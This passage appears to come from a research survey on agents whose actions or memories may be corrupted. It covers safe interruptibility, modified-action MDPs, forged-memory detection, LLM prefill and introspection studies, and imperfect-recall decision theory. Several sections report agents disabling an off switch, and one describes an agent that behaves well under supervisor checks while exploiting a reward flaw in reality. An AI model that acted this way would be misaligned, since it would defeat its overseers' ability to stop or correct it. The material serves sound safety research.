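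Since physics determines what its computer outputs, the agent might instead conclude that its choices do nothing and that it is only watching. Wyeth expects this hypothesis to lose because predicting the computer's output from physics is very hard, whereas the recomputed choices match the undisturbed actions exactly.

That reply relies on exact recomputation, which no real machine can do. A machine that approximates AIXI would find better choices with more computing time, and might then count its old mistakes as corruption. It might also conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, and try to get more. Wyeth has not been able to prove whether this would happen.

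### The reality check

In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) also have agents recompute their past actions, but for another purpose. Their environments can run a copy of the agent to compute what it would do in a situation that hasn't arisen. They call these "extended environments" too, but the extension is the access to the agent, not a corruption function. In one environment, a quarter of the rooms have a button, and the agent gains 1 for pushing it and loses 1 for leaving it alone. In each of the other rooms, the agent loses 1 if it would have pushed a button there and gains 1 if it wouldn't have. Always pushing averages −0.5 per room, and never pushing averages +0.5. Four standard learning algorithms averaged between −0.24 and −0.50.

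The *reality check* is a wrapper around a deterministic agent. The wrapped agent first checks whether every action in its history is the one it would have taken. If so, it acts as it would without the wrapper. If any action differs, it treats the history as a simulation and repeats its first action forever. Alexander and colleagues prove that the wrapper changes nothing in an ordinary environment, because the check always passes. It changes only how copies of the agent behave in histories that could never happen, which makes environments that use such copies easier to predict. Across 25 of these environments, the wrapper raised the scores of all four algorithms, from 0.54 to 0.57 for Q-learning and from 0.07 to 0.33 for PPO. Alexander and colleagues picked the environments for their theoretical interest and point out that one could design others in which the wrapper does badly.

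Action corruption makes the wrapper dangerous because the agent's actual history can now contain a mismatch. If each action has a 1% chance of being changed by a fault, the wrapped agent has about a 63% chance of freezing permanently within 100 steps. When Wyeth's agent encounters the same mismatch, it substitutes the action it would have taken and continues.

### Whisky and gold

Practical learning algorithms don't recompute their pasts, but they also have to handle differences between chosen and executed actions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a small grid where an agent walks to a gold coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode, and every step gives a reward of −1. A flask of whisky on the way gives a reward of 5, but drinking it raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so nine moves in ten become random. Since there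 are four directions, the agent then makes its intended move only $0.1 + 0.9/4 \approx 33\%$ of the time. The whisky changes a setting inside the agent, but it affects behaviour in the same way as a fault that scrambles the agent's actions.

Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for a million steps. The version that used the Q-learning update drank the whisky, and the version that used the Sarsa update walked around it.

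Both updates adjust an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward $r$ and the estimated value of the next state $s'$:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

In Sarsa's target, $a'$ is the next action the agent takes. Q-learning's target uses the best available action, whether or not the agent takes it.

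Suppose the direct path through the whisky takes four steps and the detour takes six, and ignore discounting. The detour is worth 50 − 6 = 44. Q-learning values the direct path at 50 + 5 − 4 = 51, because its target assumes the best move at every later step. The agent's random moves after drinking the whisky don't correct this error. They improve its estimate of the best route by showing where each move leads, but it still values the whisky as if it could follow that route. Sarsa's targets include the random moves, so it gives the detour a higher value if the path through the whisky takes more than 11 steps on average, since 55 − 11 = 44.

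### Modified-action decision processes

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to Q-learning being *off-policy* and Sarsa being *on-policy*. Q-learning learns the value of the best policy while following another, whereas Sarsa learns the value of the policy in use. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that this is not quite the right distinction.

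In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *modified-action Markov decision process* adds a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which is the probability that action $a$ occurs in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This function can represent a broken motor, a drunk agent or a supervisor who overrides the agent.

"The policy in use" is now ambiguous, so Sarsa splits into two on-policy algorithms. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that occurs, after any modification. *Virtual Sarsa* uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if a different action occurs. Langlois and Everitt prove that virtual Sarsa and Q-learning converge to the same values, those of the environment without modifications, provided that every action continues to occur in every state. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications to later actions but not to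 the one it is choosing. It converges if its equations have a solution, but in some environments they have none. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward, search directly for the best policy under the modifications.

These algorithms behave differently in the sorting robot example. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa command "left" under the blue lamp, as plain AIXI does, and are indifferent to whether they enter a room with a lamp. Empirical Sarsa also commands "left", but it avoids such rooms if it can. An evolution strategy can learn to command "right".

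Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI defined in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, would probably behave like empirical Sarsa. It predicts its own later actions from its past ones and optimises only the present action. If a fault kept changing its actions and its history recorded the changed actions, its predictions would come to include the fault. The paper's proof that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI assumes that the recorded actions are the agent's own choices, so it doesn't cover this case.

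Langlois and Everitt compared the algorithms in an oversight task. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. The reward for honest work is 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either place. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, with a penalty of 3. They also ran the whisky task on a smaller grid and an *off-switch* task. In the off-switch task, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the switch.

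| Algorithm | Expected reward in the oversight task | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −2.6 | Yes | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | −2.6 | Yes | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | 0.6 | No | Yes |
| Evolution strategy | 2.7 | No | Yes |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa choose reality, exploit the flaw everywhere and get caught. Empirical Sarsa accounts for this and stays in the simulation, where it can exploit the flaw freely. The evolution strategy finds a policy that does the task as intended in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality, which earns more than the reward of 1.8 for doing the task as intended in both. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the best to have, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

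### Interruptions that an agent should ignore

No algorithm in the table both avoids the whisky and leaves the off switch alone. Orseau and Armstrong had studied the off switch problem, asking how to stop an agent from learning to resist its operators. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. These shutdowns cut the expected reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the designers still consider carrying more important.

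They represent an interruption as a temporary change of policy:

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h_{<t}) = \theta_t I(h_{<t})\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h_{<t}) + \big(1-\theta_t I(h_{<t})\big)\,\pi(a \mid h_{<t})$$

Here $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy the operators impose, $I$ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines when they impose it, and $\theta_t$ is a cap that rises towards 1. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite being interrupted while learning, it comes to act as well as an optimal agent that expects no further interruptions.

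A two-state example shows how an agent can fail this test. In state 1, action $b$ gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action $a$ gives 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, $a$ also gives 1, but at least half the time the operators force $b$, which gives 0. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.5$, always choosing $a$ has a return of $1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \ldots = 2$ without interruptions but less than 1.75 with them. Always choosing $b$ has a return of 1.8. An agent that accounts for the interruptions therefore stays in state 1, where the operators don't interrupt it.

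Sarsa learns to do this, so it isn't safely interruptible. Q-learning is safely interruptible as long as it can keep exploring. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by updating it with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the operators imposed, the same change that produces virtual Sarsa. They also prove a weaker form of safe interruptibility, which holds on average over time, for an idealised agent that learns every deterministic computable environment. The agent must sometimes ignore interruptions during learning, because if operators always stop it at the same place, it can't explore beyond it. For the idealised agent, the probability of obeying an interruption at step $t$ is capped at $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$, so even after a million steps it ignores about 7% of interruptions.

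### One property, two verdicts

Q-learning ignores both the whisky's effect and the operators' interruptions because its target uses the best next action, not the one that will occur. In the whisky task, the designers want the gold, and an agent that ignores its future stumbling is less likely to deliver it. With the off switch, the designers have already accepted that an interruption may keep the agent from reaching the goal. If the agent also counts that loss, it has a reason to disable the switch. The learning algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because in both something overrides the agent's actions and lowers its reward.

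Designers can make an agent treat the cases differently by choosing which actions to record in its history. Q-learning ignores the modification if the history contains the executed action, but takes it into account if the history contains the intended action, because the modification then looks like part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt point out that an agent could therefore behave well in both tasks if the designers recorded intended actions for the whisky and executed actions for the off switch. Wyeth's recomputation recovers the intended actions when the history contains only the executed ones. Rainbow ignored interruptions in Leike and colleagues' off-switch task only after they changed their code so that the agent learned from the executed action.

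This solution works only if the modification depends on the action the agent selects in its current state. The supervisor in the oversight task looks at what the policy would do in other states, so neither this solution nor Wyeth's theorem applies. The designers must also decide in advance which interventions the agent should ignore, and an agent that ignores the off switch has no reason to keep the switch away from a thief. If operators stop a robot at 2 a.m. every night, they would like it to put down its box first, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this may require a completely different method.

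In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) gave two language-model agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, versions of both tasks without telling them what the whisky or the off switch was for. With fixed instructions, both models drank the whisky. When they could review their rewards after every three attempts and rewrite their own instructions, both learned to avoid it after one review. The same reviews didn't stop Claude from pressing the button that disabled the off switch, but it stopped pressing the button once it also received a one-bit warning after each dangerous step. Gemini's off-switch results varied too much across the three runs to compare the methods. Claude's results fit the earlier pattern, since it learned from reward alone to avoid damage to its own control but needed a separate signal from the designers to leave their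 off switch alone.

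## Whether an agent can detect false memories

An agent whose actions are corrupted can still check its observations to see what happened. If the environment can also write to the agent's memory, the record of those observations may be false. Orseau and Ring asked whether an agent with unlimited computing power could detect a false record. They found that it sometimes can, but that a false record can easily pass the only test available to the agent.

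In this model, the environment can alter only the agent's memory, and the agent is deterministic. At each step the environment outputs a complete history, which becomes the agent's memory for the next step. An environment that leaves the memory intact copies the old history and adds the latest action and observation. Other environments can output any history, and the agent acts on it as if it were true.

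### True, counterfeit and consistent histories

Let $m_t$ be the agent's memory at step $t$. The history is *true* if, at every step, $m_t$ contains exactly $t-1$ pairs of actions and observations, and each memory is the beginning of every later one, so the history grows by one pair at a time and nothing already in it changes. Any other history is *counterfeit*. A true history can still contain inaccurate observations, such as wrong temperatures from a broken thermometer.

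The agent can't check this definition directly, because that means comparing memories from different steps and it has only the present one. But it can run the same check as the reality-check wrapper. A history of $k$ steps passes, and is called *policy-consistent*, if every stored action is the one that the policy $\pi$ would have chosen after the stored observations before it:

$$\dot a_{1:k} = \pi(\dot o_{<k})$$

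The environment may have altered entries in an agent's recorded history. A deterministic program always chooses the same actions after the same observations, so the agent can test the history by checking whether its program would have chosen the recorded actions after the recorded observations. Orseau and Ring's first theorem is that a history that fails this test is certainly counterfeit.

Suppose a greenhouse controller waits in the first hour. After that, it waters the plants if its last reading was "dry" and waits if it was "wet". The table shows a true four-hour history and three false versions of it, with the altered entries in bold.

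| Hour | True history | Hour 2 reading altered | Hour 4 reading altered | Hour 2 reading and hour 3 action altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait, dry | wait, dry | wait, dry | wait, dry |
| 2 | water, wet | water, **dry** | water, wet | water, **dry** |
| 3 | wait, wet | wait, wet | wait, wet | **water**, wet |
| 4 | wait, dry | wait, dry | wait, **wet** | wait, dry |
| Passes the test | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

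If only the hour 2 reading is altered, the controller finds that it waited after a dry reading, which it would never do. Altering the hour 4 reading creates no such contradiction, because no stored action depends on that reading yet. The controller will wait in hour 5, and the dry plants will get no water. The controller can't detect the last false history because whoever wrote it knew the controller's rule and changed the next stored action to match.

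The test detects a false observation only if the observation would have changed a later action. A controller that waters every second hour regardless of its readings can't detect any false reading. When a history fails the test, the result doesn't show which entry is wrong. In the failing history, either the hour 2 reading or the hour 3 action could be false. Wyeth's modified AIXI could replace corrupted actions with recomputed ones because its observations were reliable, but here the observations are in doubt too.

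### Endless edits that pass the test

The greenhouse rule is very simple, and one might hope that nobody could fake a long history for an agent with complicated behaviour. Orseau and Ring's second theorem rules this out. They describe an environment that repeats three steps:

1. It behaves honestly for $N$ steps, and the history grows by $N$ pairs.
2. It deletes the last $N/2$ pairs.
3. It replaces the final observation in what remains with a different one, and starts again.

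With $N = 10$, the history gains ten hours and loses five in each cycle. After 1,000 hours, the environment has made 100 edits and the agent remembers 500 hours. The number of edits grows in proportion to elapsed time, and the history passes the test after every edit.

The altered history passes the agent's check because the replaced observation comes after the last remaining action, like the hour 4 reading in the table. The agent then continues from the false observation, and the actions it adds are consistent with the history because it chose them. The environment never has to predict what the agent will do, so complicated behaviour does not protect the agent. The environment also receives the agent's responses to both versions of the observation, while the agent remembers only one version. Orseau and Ring point out that the environment can therefore get more information out of the agent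 than the agent can detect.

### Adding a trustworthy clock

A clock that the environment can't alter would expose these edits, because it would show 1,000 hours when the history contains 500. Orseau and Ring call a history *watch-consistent* if it has as many steps as have really passed.

To deceive an agent with a clock, the environment must supply a false history of the full length. It can't delete part of the history and let the agent fill the gap. If it changes an old observation, it must also predict and write the actions that the agent would have taken afterwards. AIXI is uncomputable, so no computable environment can predict its actions by running a copy of it, but even an uncomputable agent may settle into behaviour that a program can predict.

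Orseau and Ring proved the two theorems above. They also make three statements about agents with a clock. They give arguments for these statements but don't prove them, saying that proofs would need more formalism.

The first is about a *prediction-seeking agent*, which earns 1 whenever its best guess about the next observation is right and 0 otherwise. One environment always sends 0 and another always sends 1. In both, the agent soon stops making mistakes, and after some number of steps $T$ a program can compute its actions. A third environment can then deceive it forever. It sends 0s for $T$ steps, swaps the history for the one the agent would have had after an equally long run of 1s, swaps it back at the next step, and keeps alternating. The agent remembers seeing only 0s at one step and only 1s at the next, but each history has the right length and contains the actions the agent would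 have taken. The environment's program can produce these histories because it can include a finite list of the agent's actions in the first $T$ steps and compute the later ones.

The same argument applies to reward-seeking agents such as AIXI. In some environments they eventually stop exploring and settle on a computable way of acting, after which the environment can write false histories for them without limit. Extra exploration may not help, because an agent that wants reward must spend an ever larger share of its time on actions it already knows to be good. An environment that can detect those times can make its edits then.

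A *knowledge-seeking agent* chooses actions that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Orseau and Ring argue that, with a clock, no environment can edit its history more than finitely many times without failing the test. Suppose an environment could always predict this agent's next action. There could then be a second environment that responds to the predicted action in the same way and to every other action differently. The agent would never take the other actions, so it would never find out which of the two environments it was in. But Orseau had already proved that a knowledge-seeking agent eventually learns its environment, so its actions can't be predictable. (They aren't random either. The agent is deterministic, but no computable environment can keep working out what it will do.)

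Orseau and Ring note that an environment might not need to predict the agent if it could turn the existing history into a different consistent one by some mechanical rule, such as swapping every 0 and 1. That swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but they haven't shown that every such rule fails. There seems to be another gap. The argument shows that the environment can't predict every action, but a single edit may need only one or two correct predictions. If the agent were predictable at infinitely many moments that the environment could recognise, the environment could make its edits then, as it can with a reward-seeking agent that explores. The claim about the knowledge-seeking agent is therefore best treated as a conjecture.

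### Encryption, changed programs and random policies

An agent might encrypt its history so that a forger without the key couldn't write a convincing false one. Orseau and Ring conclude that this works, at best, only in environments that let the agent modify its own memory, directly or indirectly. In this model, the environment writes the memory, and the agent affects it only through its actions. A robot with a notebook could write coded entries and check them later, but an agent in the environment that always sends 0 has no way to choose what its memory will contain. The agent would also need to keep the key somewhere the environment couldn't read it.

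The consistency test also assumes that the program running the test is the one that chose the actions. If engineers give the greenhouse controller a better rule, the new program will find actions in a true history that it would not have taken, and raise a false alarm. An environment that can rewrite both the program and the history can hide its edits. In the table, the history with only the hour 2 reading altered fails the test under the original rule, but passes if the environment also changes the rule to "water in hour 2 only".

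False memories are harder to detect when the agent's policy is random. Suppose the controller waters after a dry reading with probability 0.9 and otherwise waits. A stored "wait" after a dry reading then doesn't prove that the memory is false. Ten such waits in a row would be very suspicious, because the chance is one in ten billion, but a forger who knew the probabilities could avoid such patterns. If the controller chose by tossing a fair coin, every sequence of actions would be equally likely, so their probabilities couldn't help detect a forgery. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a random policy could check its history. This matters because an agent that can't trust its memory sometimes does better by acting at random.

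### Experiments with language models

Language models usually have random policies, since they pick each word according to probabilities that they compute. Much of a model's memory in a conversation is the transcript, and other people can edit it, including the model's own earlier replies. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice such edits. They found everyday questions, such as whether a model preferred indie or blockbuster games, that the model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other answer into the model's side of the conversation, and asked the model whether any of its words had been inserted. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was placed, and raised no false alarms. With the most helpful prompts, it detected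 95% of insertions into its reasoning. But models that were simply asked to continue an altered conversation almost never mentioned the change.

The models seemed to rely partly on superficial clues. Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in some replies, and removing the tags changed the results. False alarms were also common in some settings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 denied having written most of its own transcripts of successful coding tasks when asked about them.

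A model could check whether it intended a reply by working out again what it would have said, as in Orseau and Ring's test, or by consulting a stored trace of what it had been about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), an Anthropic study first released in 2025, looked for the second method. Lindsey inserted a random word, such as "bread", as a Claude model's reply, and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The models usually called the word an accident. He then added a pattern associated with "bread" to the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, at a point before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then said more often that it had meant the word. Adding the pattern after the inserted word did not have this effect, which suggests that the model consults what it stored earlier.

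That stored trace can be false too. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B open requests such as "Think of a food", sometimes with the start of an answer already inserted. After the answer was complete, they replaced the model's stored processing of the request with its processing of a narrower one, such as "Describe haggis". In the five topics where the model had reliably detected insertions, it had reported them with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99. The replacement cut the probability to below 0.01 in four of those topics and to 0.16 in the other. In all eight topics tested, a replacement in the reverse direction could also make the model report that its own freely chosen answer had been inserted. Like the greenhouse controller, the model missed a false entry when the evidence it checked the entry against had been changed to match.

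Lindsey also told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, added the pattern for a word in some trials, and asked whether they noticed anything. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the word about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A positive report from such a detector is strong evidence of an injection, but if an injection is as likely as not beforehand, the lack of a report lowers its probability only from 50% to about 44%.

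Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two large open models. Depending on which layer of the network they altered, Qwen3-235B detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B between 4.3% and 31.7%. Neither model raised a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The models often noticed a change without identifying it, and about three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". The ability appears to come from training to act as an assistant. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that, before this training, Gemma3-27B reported injections in about 40% of trials whether or not there had been one.

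Researchers dispute whether these reports show that a model can detect changes to its own state. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that injections made the small model Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether people can breathe underwater. This shift fully explained its apparent success at yes-or-no detection. Lindsey had run a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no such shift. But Llama could also identify, with up to 88% accuracy (10% by chance), which of ten sentences had been altered, and a general tendency to say "yes" can't explain that result.

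Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they pushed the model towards a topic through the prompt, without editing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injections too. Even when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. They may have detected something unusual without being able to tell whether it was in their input or their own state.

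## Choosing well when memory may have been erased or replaced

An agent that can't tell whether its memory is accurate still has to form beliefs and act. The usual theories don't help much, because they assume an agent keeps whatever it learns.

### Losing a certainty

The standard rule for changing beliefs is *conditionalisation*. When an agent learns $E$, its new probability for a claim $H$ should be its old probability for $H$ given $E$:

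$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = P_{\text{old}}(H \mid E) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(H \text{ and } E)}{P_{\text{old}}(E)}$$

Under this rule, an agent that is certain of $H$ can never come to doubt it, because if $P_{\text{old}}(H) = 1$, the fraction equals 1 for every $E$ that the agent thought possible. But a woman who is certain at breakfast that she locked the back door may reasonably be less sure a month later, when she has forgotten doing it. Conditionalisation can't account for this change because it only describes how beliefs change through learning.

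Frank Arntzenius argued in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003) that it can become unreasonable to remain certain of something even if you have forgotten nothing. In his example, the guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide how a traveller will get there. She goes over the mountains if it lands heads and by sea if it lands tails. If she goes by sea, the guardians replace her memories of the trip with memories of a mountain journey when she arrives. Otherwise they leave her memories alone. She knows these rules before she sets out.

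The coin lands heads, and the traveller crosses the mountains certain that it did. When she arrives, nobody touches her memory. Yet Arntzenius argues that her probability for heads should now drop to one half, because she would remember mountains however the coin had landed. Let $m$ be her memory of the mountains and $r$ the chance that the guardians manage to replace a sea traveller's memories. By Bayes's rule,

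$$P(\text{heads} \mid m) = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 r} = \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

In Arntzenius's story the replacement always works, so $r = 1$ and the answer is one half. If it works only one time in ten, the answer is about 0.91. Her memory is true in every case, but she can stay certain of it only if the replacement never works.

The traveller really remembers the mountains, whereas a sea traveller only seems to. A real memory may be better evidence than a fake one, but she can't use that difference, because she would feel just as sure if her memory were fake.

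The calculation starts from the even odds she had before the toss, not from the certainty she had on the road. This suggests that the agent should fix its initial probabilities once and, at every later time, condition them on all the evidence it has at that time. If it loses evidence, it also loses the certainty that rested on that evidence. The essay *Person moments make sense of anthropics* likewise holds that Arntzenius's cases require no change of belief beyond conditioning on evidence. This repair fails if the guardians can also rewrite the agent's initial probabilities.

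### When to trust one's later beliefs

In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle*, which tells people to defer to their own future opinions:

$$P_{\text{now}}(H \mid P_{\text{later}}(H) = x) = x$$

If a forecaster knows that tomorrow's satellite pictures will lead her to put the chance of rain at 70%, she should put it at 70% today. This principle follows from probability theory for an agent that is sure it will only gain evidence and will conditionalise on it.

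The traveller violates this principle. On the mountain road she knows that she will later assign one half to heads, so under the principle she should assign one half now, while looking at the mountains. Before the toss her present and future probabilities are both one half, so the conflict begins only when she learns something she expects to lose.

Ordinary forgetting has the same effect. In an example from William Talbott (1991), someone eating spaghetti knows that in a year they will have forgotten the dinner and will judge how likely it is that they had spaghetti that night from how often they eat it. If they eat it one night in ten, the reflection principle requires them to be only 10% confident now that they are eating spaghetti. David Christensen, also in 1991, imagined a drug that makes people believe they can fly. Expecting to take the drug gives someone no reason to believe beforehand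 that they can fly.

Van Fraassen defended the principle with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. The traveller seems open to one. If the coin lands heads, a bookmaker meets her on the mountain road and sells her a ticket for 90p that pays £1 on heads. In Shangri-La he sells her a second ticket for 45p that pays £1 on tails. Each looks cheap at the time, but she has paid £1.35 and will collect £1. If the coin lands tails, he meets her on the sea road instead and sells her the two tickets at the same prices, with heads and tails swapped.

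*Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla, 2016) describes two kinds of reply. Some philosophers conclude that bets spread over time can't show that anyone is irrational. That conclusion would also rule out a well-known argument for conditionalisation, so others look for a difference between the bets used against people who violate conditionalisation and those used against people who violate reflection.

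Christensen pointed out that a bookmaker can also profit from a husband and wife who disagree, by selling each of them the bet the other would refuse. The couple lose money between them, but neither is irrational. The traveller on the road and the traveller in Shangri-La disagree in a similar way. In *Distorted Reflection* (2009), Briggs distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherent beliefs from those that reveal only self-doubt, and puts the book against reflection in the second group. Briggs says an agent should correct its forecast of its later opinion for any distortion it expects. For the traveller on the mountain road, the correction is one half, the difference between her confidence now and her confidence later.

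The traveller's bets support this diagnosis. The bookmaker profits because he remembers how the coin landed and she no longer has grounds for being sure, and anyone can lose money to someone who knows more. She could also refuse his second ticket if she knew his strategy, since he offers a bet on tails in Shangri-La only when the coin has landed heads.

On *time-slice* views of rationality, what a person should believe depends only on the evidence she has at that moment, and her earlier beliefs have no special authority. She should defer to her future self only as she would to any other expert, and a future self who has lost the relevant evidence isn't an expert. This fits the traveller's case well. It is less clear how these views explain why people should stick to their plans, which matters once the agent has to act.

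In *Stopping to Reflect* (2004), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane dispute that Arntzenius's examples reveal a limit to the two principles. In probability theory, a *stopping time* is a moment that an observer can recognise when it arrives, using the information she has by then. If reflection is a claim about such moments, for people whose information only grows, then it never applied to the traveller and she isn't a counterexample. On either reading, an agent that expects its memory to be edited can't rely on reflection.

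### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein (1997) shifted the problem from what an agent should believe to what it should choose. In their example, a driver sits in a bar, planning his way home along a motorway with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous district (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel (payoff 1). The exits look identical, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

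He can't plan to take the second exit, because he can't tell which one it is. A plan to exit always takes him into the dangerous district, and a plan to drive on always takes him to the motel, so the best deterministic plan is worth 1. If he instead drives on with probability $p$ at each exit, he gets home with probability $p(1-p)$ and reaches the motel with probability $p^2$. His expected payoff is

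$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals $4/3$. With a perfect memory he would not need to randomise, because the expected payoff would be linear in the probability at each exit, and so highest at 0 or 1. Here the same probability applies at both exits, so the payoff is a curve that peaks between 0 and 1.

The difficulty begins when the driver reaches an exit and thinks again. If he follows his plan on 300 trips, he stands at the first exit 300 times and at the second 200 times, so he should put the probability that this is the first at $\alpha = 3/5$. If it is the second, driving on with probability $p$ is worth $p + 4(1-p) = 4 - 3p$. Suppose he chooses a new $p$ and will use it at any later exit as well. His expected payoff is then

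$$\alpha(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4-3p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/3$. He has learned nothing that he didn't expect to learn, yet he wants to abandon his plan. If he keeps revising $\alpha$ to match his latest $p$, the only value he has no wish to change is $4/9$. As a plan made in the bar, that is worth about 1.19, less than the $4/3$ he started with.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in the same year that the driver at an exit controls only what he does at that exit. He will face the same reasoning at the other exit, but he can't make that decision from here. Let $q$ be the probability of driving on at the other exit, which he now takes as fixed. The payoff from driving on here with probability $p$ is

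$$\alpha\, p\,(4-3q) + (1-\alpha)(4-3p).$$

With $q = 2/3$ and $\alpha = 3/5$, this is $1.2p + 1.6 - 1.2p$, which equals 1.6 for every $p$. He can't gain by departing from his plan, so the conflict disappears. This is true only when $q = 2/3$. For example, if he planned always to drive on, he would want to exit now, and if he planned always to exit, he would want to drive on.

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) describe two ways the driver can reason at an exit and still favor the best plan. The first uses *causal decision theory*, which assumes that a choice at this exit doesn't affect the choice at the other, and counts every visit to an exit when assigning probabilities, as Aumann, Hart and Perry did. The second uses *evidential decision theory*, which treats a choice at this exit as evidence that the driver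 chooses the same way at the other. This approach gives each whole trip the probability it had at the start, however many exits the trip passes. Every trip reaches at least one exit, so the driver again calculates $4p - 3p^2$.

The calculation that produced $1/3$ combines the causal method's belief rule with the evidential method's assumption about choice. It counts the second exit twice, once when the driver imagines standing there and again when he imagines reaching it from the first.

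The causal method gives the right answer for a reason that holds generally. At an exit, the advantage of driving on over leaving is $(4-6p)/(1+p)$. The numerator is the slope of the planned payoff, $4p - 3p^2$, and the denominator is the average number of exits he reaches on a trip. The advantage of changing a single action is therefore zero where that slope is zero.

### Choosing the whole policy in advance

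The slope of the expected payoff can be zero at points that are not local maxima. Tewolde and colleagues give a game with two decisions. At one, which the agent may face more than once without knowing it, the agent chooses between L, C and R. At the other, it chooses between X and Y. If $l$, $r$, $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities of L, R, X and Y, the expected payoff is $5lrx + ry$.

An agent that plans always to choose C and X earns 0. The causal method permits this plan, because the payoff of 5 requires both L and R, and changing one action gives at most one of them. The evidential method rules it out, since choosing L and R with equal probability at every visit earns 1.25. But the evidential method still permits the plan "always R, then Y", which earns 1, because the agent would have to change both decisions together to do better. An agent is sure to find the policy that earns 1.25 only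 if it compares whole policies.

This is much of the case for choosing the whole policy in advance. The agent assigns an action, or probabilities of actions, to every memory state it might be in, and picks the assignment with the highest expected payoff under the probabilities it starts with. It never needs to decide how likely it is to be at the first exit. By definition, no other way of choosing can do better by that measure.

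The Shangri-La traveller can also use this method to choose sensibly without a rule for losing certainty. Before the toss, she considers whether to pay 80p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, if she is offered one when she arrives remembering mountains. She will remember mountains either way, so buying gains 20p if the coin lands heads and loses 80p if it lands tails, an average loss of 30p. Her policy should therefore be to refuse. She would refuse any price above 50p, just as she would if she believed heads had a probability of one half.

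But on the mountain road she knows that the coin landed heads, and she would like to arrive with the policy "buy". Her choice of policy therefore depends on when she makes it. The policy she chose before the toss does best on average over many journeys, but "buy" does best on this one. However, a traveller who came by sea would also remember resolving on a mountain road to buy. To benefit from what she learned on the road, the traveller needs a record that the guardians can't fake. Without one, the earlier policy is safer, because she chose it before she learned anything they could fake.

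Planning in advance has other drawbacks. The agent must foresee every memory state that matters and assign reasonable probabilities to the ways something might edit its memory. A policy best suited to random erasures may do badly against a deceiver, as happened with the warehouse robot that always followed its label.

### What forgetting costs

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of forgetting by dividing the best expected payoff with perfect recall by the best without it. If the driver could remember passing the first exit, he would get home every time, for a payoff of 4. Without that memory, his best expected payoff is $4/3$, so his ratio is 3.

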